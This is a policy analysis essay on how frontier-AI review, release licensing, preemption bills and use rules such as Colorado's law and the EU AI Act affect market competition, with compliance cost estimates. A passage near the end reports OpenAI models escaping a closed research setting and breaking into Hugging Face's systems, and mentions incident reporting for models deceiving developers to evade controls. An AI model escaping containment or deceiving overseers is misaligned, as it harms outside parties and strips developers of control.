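The United States now has something between a waiting period and a veto. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The public may get the models later still, so the total wait can exceed 30 days.

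The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly rejected the draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August and presented it to a group of companies three days later, but did not publish it, so outsiders know its contents only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access.

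Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean that developers might have to restrict their own staff's use of new models. That would burden the leaders in particular, because they use their models to build the next ones. The loss may be small, though, because officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and staff could have used earlier versions for months by then.

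Accounts of who attended the August meeting differ. Fortune (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Semafor reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Both accounts could be true if only a few smaller companies attended. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework.

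Knowing the test criteria early probably matters less today than it will later. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so most challengers have nothing to prepare for. But a challenger that catches up will face a test whose criteria its rivals have known for months or years. It can ask the government whether its model counts as covered, but that is a poor substitute for reading the rules. Semafor also reported industry concerns that companies that officials hadn't briefed might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

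Another problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, since they don't depend on developers' fees, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, so a fairer review could also be slower.

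### Voluntary in name

The first real interventions came before the framework existed. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". His reasoning is in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by a liberal think tank, and rests on a sequence of events:

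- **12 June.** Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which temporarily took them away from the public. Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed officials since April.
- **26 June.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news".
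- **8 July.** Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one does. After what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. People on the right reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

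This regime is legally weak. Just Security explains that a mandatory permit would need statutory backing, and that courts would quickly block one without it. But the government would still have its export powers, and a developer would have to sue it in the middle of a launch, which startups are less able to do than Anthropic.

So far these interventions have hit the two market leaders, which doesn't easily fit the idea that rules simply protect incumbents. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission and Anthropic temporarily lost its best products, while developers behind them carried on. The larger danger to competition is that officials can treat companies differently. Conner imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving that of a competitor his family has invested in. The Center for Technology and Innovation at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida,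 warns that an administration that controls a lab's access to revenue can extract concessions. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when its models came under export controls. Outsiders can't tell whether that dispute affected the decision, partly because there are no published criteria to compare the decision with.

The framework was still secret in the autumn. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined in early November to hand over key documents about it, despite reaching an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

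Congress hasn't settled the matter either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block models and override state AI laws. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again.

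### Aviation agency, industry watchdog, world forum or auditors

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all called for outside scrutiny of frontier models within about five weeks in June and July. Anthropic's Dario Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, modelled his on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The plan from OpenAI's Sam Altman resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that a bipartisan group of House members released in June, relies on private auditors.

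| | Who tests | When | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | Before release | Yes, from the start |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days before release | Not at first; reviews could later become a condition of selling |
| Altman | Experts in a US-led international forum | Not specified | Indirectly, by withholding access to models and markets |
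| Great American AI Act draft | Private auditors with state licences | After training, twice a year | No |

Amodei would have outside testers check models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only over these dangers, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism. These limits would help newcomers because officials couldn't refuse a model for its politics or its price. Amodei would also let several private testers compete, which should make testers less scarce.

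Hassabis wanted the watchdog he proposed to be working within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported. The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box quickly supported the proposal, according to Fortune (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template.

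A body like this could pay well enough to hire good testers, which a government agency often can't. But the largest firms might provide most of its money and experts, and its tests could then fit the way those firms already work, for example by assuming that the developer controls the model after release. Seats for smaller and open-weight developers would reduce this risk.

Altman's proposed forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that join and follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). For a company that builds its own models, losing access to OpenAI's is a much smaller threat than losing access to markets, and if markets were at stake, it would matter a great deal who decided which developers qualified. The forum would also turn its members into customers of the leading labs.

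The Great American AI Act draft would cause the least delay. Zweifel-Keegan stresses in *A view from DC* that no federal agency could veto a release. Large developers would face two audits a year and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft also protects auditors from some liability, which should attract more auditors and lower their fees. But if the law covered five large developers, auditors would share only ten audits a year, and one that lost a client could lose a fifth of the market. That gives auditors a reason to be lenient with incumbents. A newcomer would also have to hire one of the few firms that already audit its rivals.

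### Sacks against Amodei

The public argument peaked in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei defended the company on X. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He said that models would wait in long lines for approval, that China would not impose the same constraints on itself, and that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided mostly with Amodei. Kahn noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

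The restaurant comparison works for the cost of compliance but less well for delay. A restaurant that opens a month late will still have its customers, but if a model is delayed by a month, a competitor may release a better one in the meantime.

Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited size exemptions in the California bills and a testing process that is stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

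The effect of Sacks's queues would depend on how many models need testing. Suppose one team can review 24 models a year. If models arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average time from submission to decision of 12/(24 − *m*) months, where *m* is the number of models submitted each year.

| Models submitted a year | Average time to a decision |
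|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month |
| 15 | 1.3 months |
| 18 | 2 months |
| 22 | 6 months |
| 24 or more | Grows without limit |

Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests which row is realistic. A rule that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to 14 to 16 models a year, which would mean a wait of about six weeks. A rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would apply to an average of almost 22 models a year until the end of 2028, which would mean a six-month wait for many small developers as well as the leaders.

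So Sacks is right if the rule is broad and the testing staff is small, and Amodei is right if the rule is narrow and follows the frontier. More funding could also shorten the queue. Doubling the testing staff, to allow 48 reviews a year, would cut the six-month wait to two weeks. The Great American AI Act draft would give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, some of it to build and oversee the audit programme.

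Even under a well-designed rule, Amodei's argument has a weak point, because a challenger faces lighter tests only while it is behind. When it builds something better than the leaders have, it becomes a frontier developer and faces the strictest tests for the first time, while its rivals have been through them repeatedly. Firms can also outgrow size exemptions, but by then they can usually afford to comply, whereas experience with testers is harder to buy quickly. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers take practice tests on weaker models.

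Delaying a leader's release also delays part of its followers' progress, because followers learn from released models, including by training on their answers. This offsets some of the benefit followers get from having more time to catch up with what customers can buy.

Sacks's point about China is strongest for closed models that compete directly with Chinese ones. American firms could lose customers abroad if the American models are delayed. Kahn correctly replies that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones, but labelling takes much less time than a safety review.

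### When a release can't be undone

Open-weight developers are the most exposed to approval rules, whatever their size, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban accounts and switch the model off. The Commerce Department could remove Fable and Mythos from the public in June because Anthropic controlled every copy.

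Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability that testers miss, and that somebody discovers it a month after release. The developer of a closed model can then stop the harm. An open-weight model might stay in use for another 23 months, so if harm builds up steadily, its expected harm is 24 times as large. To keep the expected harm the same for both, a regulator would need to be confident that the chance of a missed danger in the open model was below about 0.2%. That would require longer testing, and in Carpenter's model of drug approval, a regulator that can't withdraw its decision has good reason to wait.

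The safety case for stricter tests is therefore reasonable, but so is the worry about competition, because the challengers with the most users make open-weight models. A developer could offer its model as a closed service for some months, then publish the parameters once problems have had time to appear. But small developers publish their models partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves.

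The August framework avoids the problem by leaving out open models. Nolan notes that this could help companies that are catching up by putting fewer obstacles in their way, but it could also push customers towards closed models that look government-approved. The exemption also covers the open models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Amodei described reports of a different plan, in which officials would also test open-weight models as they got closer to the frontier. Companies can't tell which account is right without seeing the text.

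Rigsby reports in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* that 25 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, have urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to the news site AskFuzz, the companies concede in their letter that developers lose control of a model's parameters after release, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need systems comparable to the attackers'. Many of the signatories are large companies, and some benefit commercially from open models. Nvidia sells more chips, and Microsoft more cloud computing, when customers run their own models.

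### Checking before the training run

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during development. In July, some OpenAI models escaped the closed setting where the company was studying them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and by mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn.

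California's SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to act earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. After training but before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause serious harm. An early version of the bill asked developers to judge before training whether they could rule out dangerous abilities, and eased the duties of those that could.

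SB 1047 did not require developers to get permission before training, so it would probably have affected competition about as much as a requirement to publish a safety plan. Its shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so open-weight developers would not have had to recall models they had already published. Amodei says Anthropic was ambivalent about the bill and objected to its cost exemption, which was lower than the $500 million revenue threshold California later chose for SB 53.

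A permit to start training would be very different, because the assessor would have to judge from the developer's earlier models. An incumbent has many of these, while a newcomer may have one or none.

A developer could also lose money on idle chips while it waited for a permit. Renting the roughly 37,000 chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $1.8 million a day. A developer that had reserved them and then waited 30 days would lose $53 million, a third of the cost of the run. An incumbent could use the chips in the meantime to serve customers or run experiments, but a startup that had raised money for a single run would have much less use for them. The startup could avoid most of the loss if the regulator accepted its application before it signed the lease.

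## Do rules on how AI is used concentrate the market less?

A use rule applies only once somebody uses the finished model, so it wouldn't leave chips idle or delay a release. Many investors and startup founders want governments to regulate only how AI is used, partly because they think this would do less to protect the largest companies.

Matt Perault, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments have long regulated what people do with a technology instead of how it is made. American law put no duties on the protocols underneath the internet, for example, but people who broke the law online were still liable. Training a model already takes huge amounts of compute and rare talent, he says, so extra duties on developers would hurt startups most, because only large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to comply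 with them. He adds that these duties do little for consumers, since fraud is illegal with or without AI.

Andreessen Horowitz makes money when AI startups grow. Its funds have backed model developers such as Mistral and xAI, which training-stage rules would burden, and application companies such as the maker of Cursor, which use rules could burden. Perault asks for few use rules, and his proposals are much lighter than requiring an audit of every hiring tool. He mainly wants prosecutors trained to enforce existing fraud, antitrust and civil rights laws, and would accept new laws only where evidence of a risk justified their cost.

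Perault's history is also selective. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it, and drug regulators inspect the factories that make medicines. Governments tend to regulate how a product is made when a defect could kill many people before anyone could sue. Precedent supports Perault more if a frontier model is like a hammer, his own comparison, than if it is like an aircraft.

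### Who pays for a use rule?

A chain of dental clinics in Colorado might rank job applicants with software it bought from a vendor, which built the software on another company's language model. The chain is the deployer, meaning the business that uses the AI system.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the clinics to tell applicants that they use the software. If the software influences a rejection, the clinics must explain its role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, its known limits and the kinds of data behind it. The company that made the language model may have no duties, because the law excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets it for decisions like these and its terms of use prohibit them. An incumbent with a general chatbot can therefore avoid the law by prohibiting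 these uses in its terms, but a startup that sells a hiring tool can't.

The vendor's costs are mostly fixed, so a small vendor has to recover more of them from each customer than a large one does.

Deployers also have a reason to prefer large suppliers. If vetting a new supplier costs the clinics $3,000 in legal and staff time, they will choose a small vendor's tool only if it is worth at least $3,000 more to them than a tool from a supplier they have already vetted. If they buy payroll, scheduling and hiring software from one large company, they vet one supplier instead of three.

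A large supplier can also promise to pay if a customer gets sued. Several leading AI companies already do this for copyright claims, and few startups could afford to match them. Colorado's law limits this for discrimination claims by voiding contract clauses that protect a vendor or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory acts. Courts must instead divide liability according to each party's fault. The parties can still buy insurance, and an insurer may charge less to cover a tool it already knows.

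Other parts of the law help small firms. A deployer can give the initial notice through a prominent link. A vendor has to describe training data only "to the extent known", which helps a startup whose tool runs on an open-weight model with undisclosed data. But a company that builds a tool only for its own use avoids all the vendor's duties, and large employers are more likely to be able to build their own.

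The startup founders Perault wants to protect are also complaining, largely about rules on use. According to an opinion piece in Fortune, a three-person team building a hiring tool often faces the same basic obligations as a company of a thousand. At a June event that an industry group sponsored, founders told Axios that small teams could not keep up with fifty states' laws.

### Where the main use rules stand

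| Rule | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendors of AI for jobs, education, credit and policing, among other uses, must manage risks and document the system; deployers must oversee its use | Duties start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Colorado SB 189 | Vendors document their tools; deployers notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
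| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers publish a yearly independent bias audit of their hiring tools and notify candidates | In force since 2023, with weak enforcement |

The European duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards first, which turn broad legal requirements into concrete procedures. The delay should help small vendors in particular, because following a published standard is much cheaper than getting a custom legal opinion.

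The delay also puts later entrants at a disadvantage. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Vendors now have another 16 months to qualify for that exemption. It resembles the environmental standards Stavins studied, which were stricter for new factories than for old ones. In AI, earlier vendors may not keep this advantage for long, because they keep replacing the models inside their products.

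Colorado's AI law has become much lighter. The 2024 version required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess their systems every year. Those three requirements are gone, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). But the new version covers more kinds of software, including tools that only check whether an answer falls within an acceptable range.

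The change followed a presidential order criticising the old law and a lawsuit against it, which the model developer xAI filed and the Justice Department joined. So at least one company that trains frontier models thought a use rule was worth challenging in court. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new law to start on schedule unless the suit delayed it. Enforcement will probably be modest. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time job for it in the first year, and until 2030 most offenders will get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

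New York City has the most experience with rules on how AI is used. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller's report called enforcement "ineffective". A rule like this is unlikely to change the market much, because the cost falls mainly on employers who choose to comply.

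Under the New York law, a large vendor can also sell compliance along with its software. An audit needs data on how the tool scored real applicants, and the city's rules let vendors pool data from many employers, so a vendor with hundreds of customers can commission one audit for all of them. A newcomer has no such data and must use test data instead. Small employers benefit from the shared audit, but it gives them another reason to buy from an established vendor.

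### Where does development end and use begin?

The Great American AI Act draft would write a version of Perault's distinction into federal law. For three years, it would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use or deploy AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In exchange, the federal government would take on the safety reports and audits of frontier developers.

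The draft defines development as anything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The ban would therefore cover state rules on release as well as training.

The draft could also override some rules on use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would look at a law's effect instead of its label. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do. A state law on chatbots for children might fail the same test if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law too, presumably because of what that law requires of developers.

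The Future of Privacy Forum has a similar concern, since many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers. It thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one requiring changes to training or design.

The FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, distinguishes more clearly between rules on developing AI and rules on using it. It would block only new state requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for deployers and users, as well as laws protecting minors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

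Neither proposal would help the founders at the Axios event much. Most startups never train a frontier model, so the state laws they must follow are mostly laws on how AI is used, which both proposals are meant to leave in place. Preempting only development rules would help companies that train models, but a startup selling hiring software in twenty states would still have to check twenty sets of rules.

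### What happened under Europe's privacy law

No rule on AI use has been in force long enough, and enforced enough, for researchers to measure its effect on competition. The best substitute evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It requires a legal basis for handling personal data and makes companies responsible for the suppliers they share data with.

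Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy & Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising, analytics and hosting services. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. The average fell from 14.4 to 12.4 per site, and the number of advertising vendors fell by 24%. Concentration among vendors, measured by the HHI, rose by 17% because websites were more likely to keep the biggest ones.

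Concentration can rise even if the biggest vendor loses customers. Suppose a leading vendor works with 800 of 1,000 websites and ten small vendors work with 120 each. If the leader drops to 760 sites and each small vendor to 94, total vendor use falls by 15%. But the leader's share grows from 40% to 45%, and the HHI rises by about 18%, from 1,960 to 2,304.

The increase came mostly from vendors that handled personal data, especially those owned by Facebook and Google. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors have more resources for compliance and that websites may prefer them because their products are better. Both explanations would apply to the dental clinics choosing hiring software.

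By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, concludes from this study that small firms are at a growing disadvantage. That conclusion is too strong because the effect was mostly temporary, but the advertising result suggests that a strictly enforced rule could have a lasting effect.

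The evidence on mobile apps is more alarming. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that entry of new ones fell by half. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that app use and the benefit consumers got from apps would both fall by about a third in the long run.

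The drop in new apps matters because GDPR seems to have removed good apps almost as readily as bad ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the paper, reports that entry fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. If 100 new apps had previously produced ten successes, 53 would now produce fewer than six, so the success rate would go from 10% to at most about 11%. The main weakness of this evidence is that GDPR affected most of the store at about the same time, which makes it hard to know how many apps would have appeared without the law.

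GDPR is an imperfect stand-in for a use rule because it requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and training a model on it, as well as for using it in a decision about somebody. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) predicts that companies that deal directly with consumers will have an advantage over outside advertising firms. In AI, a developer with millions of account holders could have a similar advantage because it can ask them for permission to train on their conversations. That advantage would come from control of an input, as with a data licence.

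The vendor study is the closer guide to use rules, because websites choosing vendors are in much the same position as employers choosing AI tools. The app study is partly about development, since GDPR made apps take longer to build. The large drop in market entry it found is as much a warning about development rules as about use rules. GDPR's fines can also reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, so its effects are probably larger than those of a light law like Colorado's would be.

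### Two markets to measure

A use rule can make the market for AI applications more concentrated without affecting the market for models. Suppose 40 vendors of equal size sell hiring tools, and a costly audit drives out all but 16. Ten of the original vendors built on an open-weight model from one challenger, and the rest divided their business equally between two incumbents. What happens to the model market depends on which vendors leave:

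| | Before the audit rule | After, if all kinds of vendor leave equally | After, if vendors using the open model leave first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| HHI among vendors | 250 | 625 | 625 |
| Vendors using the open model | 10 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 1 (6%) |
| HHI among model developers | 3,438 | 3,438 | 4,434 |

The last column is plausible if small vendors choose open models because they are cheap, and large ones buy from an incumbent through their usual cloud provider. Deployers might also ask vendors which model a tool uses and prefer a well-known one. But hiring, credit and insurance tools are probably a small part of what businesses spend on models, so even a harsh audit rule would have little effect on the overall market shares of Anthropic and OpenAI.

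A duty to license expensive training data could reduce the number of model developers while thousands of application companies stayed in business. Those companies might pay more for access to a model, but so would their competitors.

Rules on how AI is used therefore probably do less than training-stage rules to protect the leading model developers, as Perault claims. But he treats "Little Tech" as one group, though it includes both startups that train models and the much larger number that build on them. An expensive use rule is worse than a training-stage rule for startups that build on existing models, because its fixed cost is large next to the cost of starting an application company.

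Model developers are also starting to sell applications. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents and other finished products, which compete with those of some companies that buy their models. If strict use rules drove out independent vendors, the developers could take over the vendors' customers.

### What use rules cannot reach

Some of the most serious harms from AI may not involve a deployer. If hackers steal a model's parameters, they can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a hiring or lending law is irrelevant to them. Criminal law can punish hackers, but the police may be unable to catch them if they work for a foreign government. Criminal law also doesn't require the developer to protect the model. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing their parameters.

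A model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perault's hammer comparison fails here, because a hammer can't do harm on its own. Existing law might make OpenAI pay for the damage, but liability works badly when the damage could exceed what a developer can pay.

Internal use is a less clear case. A government could regulate how developers use their own models, for example by requiring a person to approve certain actions an AI agent takes during research. Use rules like Colorado's don't do this, because they protect people affected by decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Regulators would also need to learn what happens inside the company, and the obvious source is the developer's own reports.

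The FRONTIER Act would require such reports from large developers. All frontier developers would have to report incidents such as stolen parameters, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. In an emergency, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge either in court. Such an order would affect competition much as a power to block releases would.

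## What do compliance cost estimates show?

Published estimates of what an AI rule costs one company range from about $7,000 for a privacy risk assessment to about €1.4 million for testing and documenting a very large model. A smaller compliance cost can deter entry more than a larger one, because the effect depends on how large the cost is relative to the other costs of entry, and a startup selling hiring software may spend thousands of times less than a frontier developer. Almost all the figures are forecasts, and many come from people who wanted the rule passed or stopped.

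### Where the 17% comes from

The most quoted estimate is that the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI. It comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' (2021) *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission paid for while preparing the Act. They took an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks that five requirements would create, estimated the time for each, and added purchases and new staff. The requirement for accuracy and robustness cost the most, at €10,733, and the one on training data the least, at €2,763. All five came to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000.

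That is the cost for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. After subtracting what companies would do anyway and allowing for learning, the study cut its estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, or 11% of the cost of building the system. The percentage also depends on the size of the system. For one that cost €5 million to build and needed three times as much compliance work, it would be less than 2%.

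The 17% figure became famous through the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably multiplied 17% by all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The study put these at 10% of the total, and the Commission at 5 to 15%. Most companies also already meet some of the requirements.

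The study's own projection for Europe, including certification, totals €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025, a seventh of Mueller's figure. A few weeks before CEPS's correction, Mueller said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depends on what fraction of systems count as high-risk. The total does depend on this fraction, but even at 15% the projection would reach only about €6.6 billion.

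The correction has not spread as widely as the original figure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still puts the Act's share of an AI system's total expense at up to 17%, and omits the qualification that this applies only to high-risk systems.

### The cost of a quality management system

CEPS's reply is weaker on another of Mueller's claims, that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Most of that would go on a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, checking and monitoring products. CEPS said it had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that Mueller had probably just added the two. But CEPS's study also adds them, giving a first-year cost of up to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no existing system.

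The study assumes that half of most set-up costs are the same for every firm and that the other half grows with the number of staff. The first row below applies its formula to a smaller company.

| Employees | First-year cost, one product | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

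Commission staff left this cost out of the official impact assessment. According to the article on ITIF's website, they said counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. That may be true of established companies, but it may not apply to new ones. In medical devices, according to Renda and colleagues, most established firms had such a system, while many software-only companies were facing the cost for the first time. A 50-person firm that already has a quality system would pay €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year, €57,000 to €117,000 less than a newcomer of the same size. Much of this spending would also cover the firm's next product.

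The estimate relies heavily on one specialist at Philips, though six of the eleven people who gave written feedback at a workshop thought his figures were the most realistic. Most of the experts there thought the study's wage of €32 an hour was too low. At twice that wage, the employee who looks after the system would cost €124,800 a year instead of €62,400. The study also omits the cost of outside legal advice, which small firms are more likely to need. Some companies told the researchers they might avoid regulated products, which estimates of compliance spending would not capture.

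### California's official figures

California commissioned economists to forecast the cost of new rules under its privacy law. One rule requires some businesses to assess privacy risks, and another lets consumers opt out of automated decisions about things like jobs and housing. The economists estimated that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business. Programming the opt-out would take 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810. Costs in later years would be 15 to 30% of those in the first year.

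These figures assume that a company's own staff do the work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, another analysis published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, notes that many small businesses would have to hire outsiders. At its market rate of $148 an hour, the risk assessment would cost $17,760. At its rate of $395 an hour for engineers, the opt-out would cost $94,800 to $142,200. A small firm could therefore pay three or four times as much as a large one for the same work.

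The analysis is less reliable on totals. It puts the ten-year cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the state's annual figures, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $0.8 billion. The totals for the opt-out rule also look ten times too high.

The analysis also included estimates from three chatbots prompted to act as compliance officers, two of which put the cost of risk assessments at about ten times the official estimate. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no invoices to work from. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, is a better reason to doubt official estimates. The office examined 200 official paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

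### Tests, audits and security at the frontier

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The memo estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which the nonprofit considered the harshest version under negotiation. The estimate assumes that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test each model for at least three months, and that outside evaluators would also test it.

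| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
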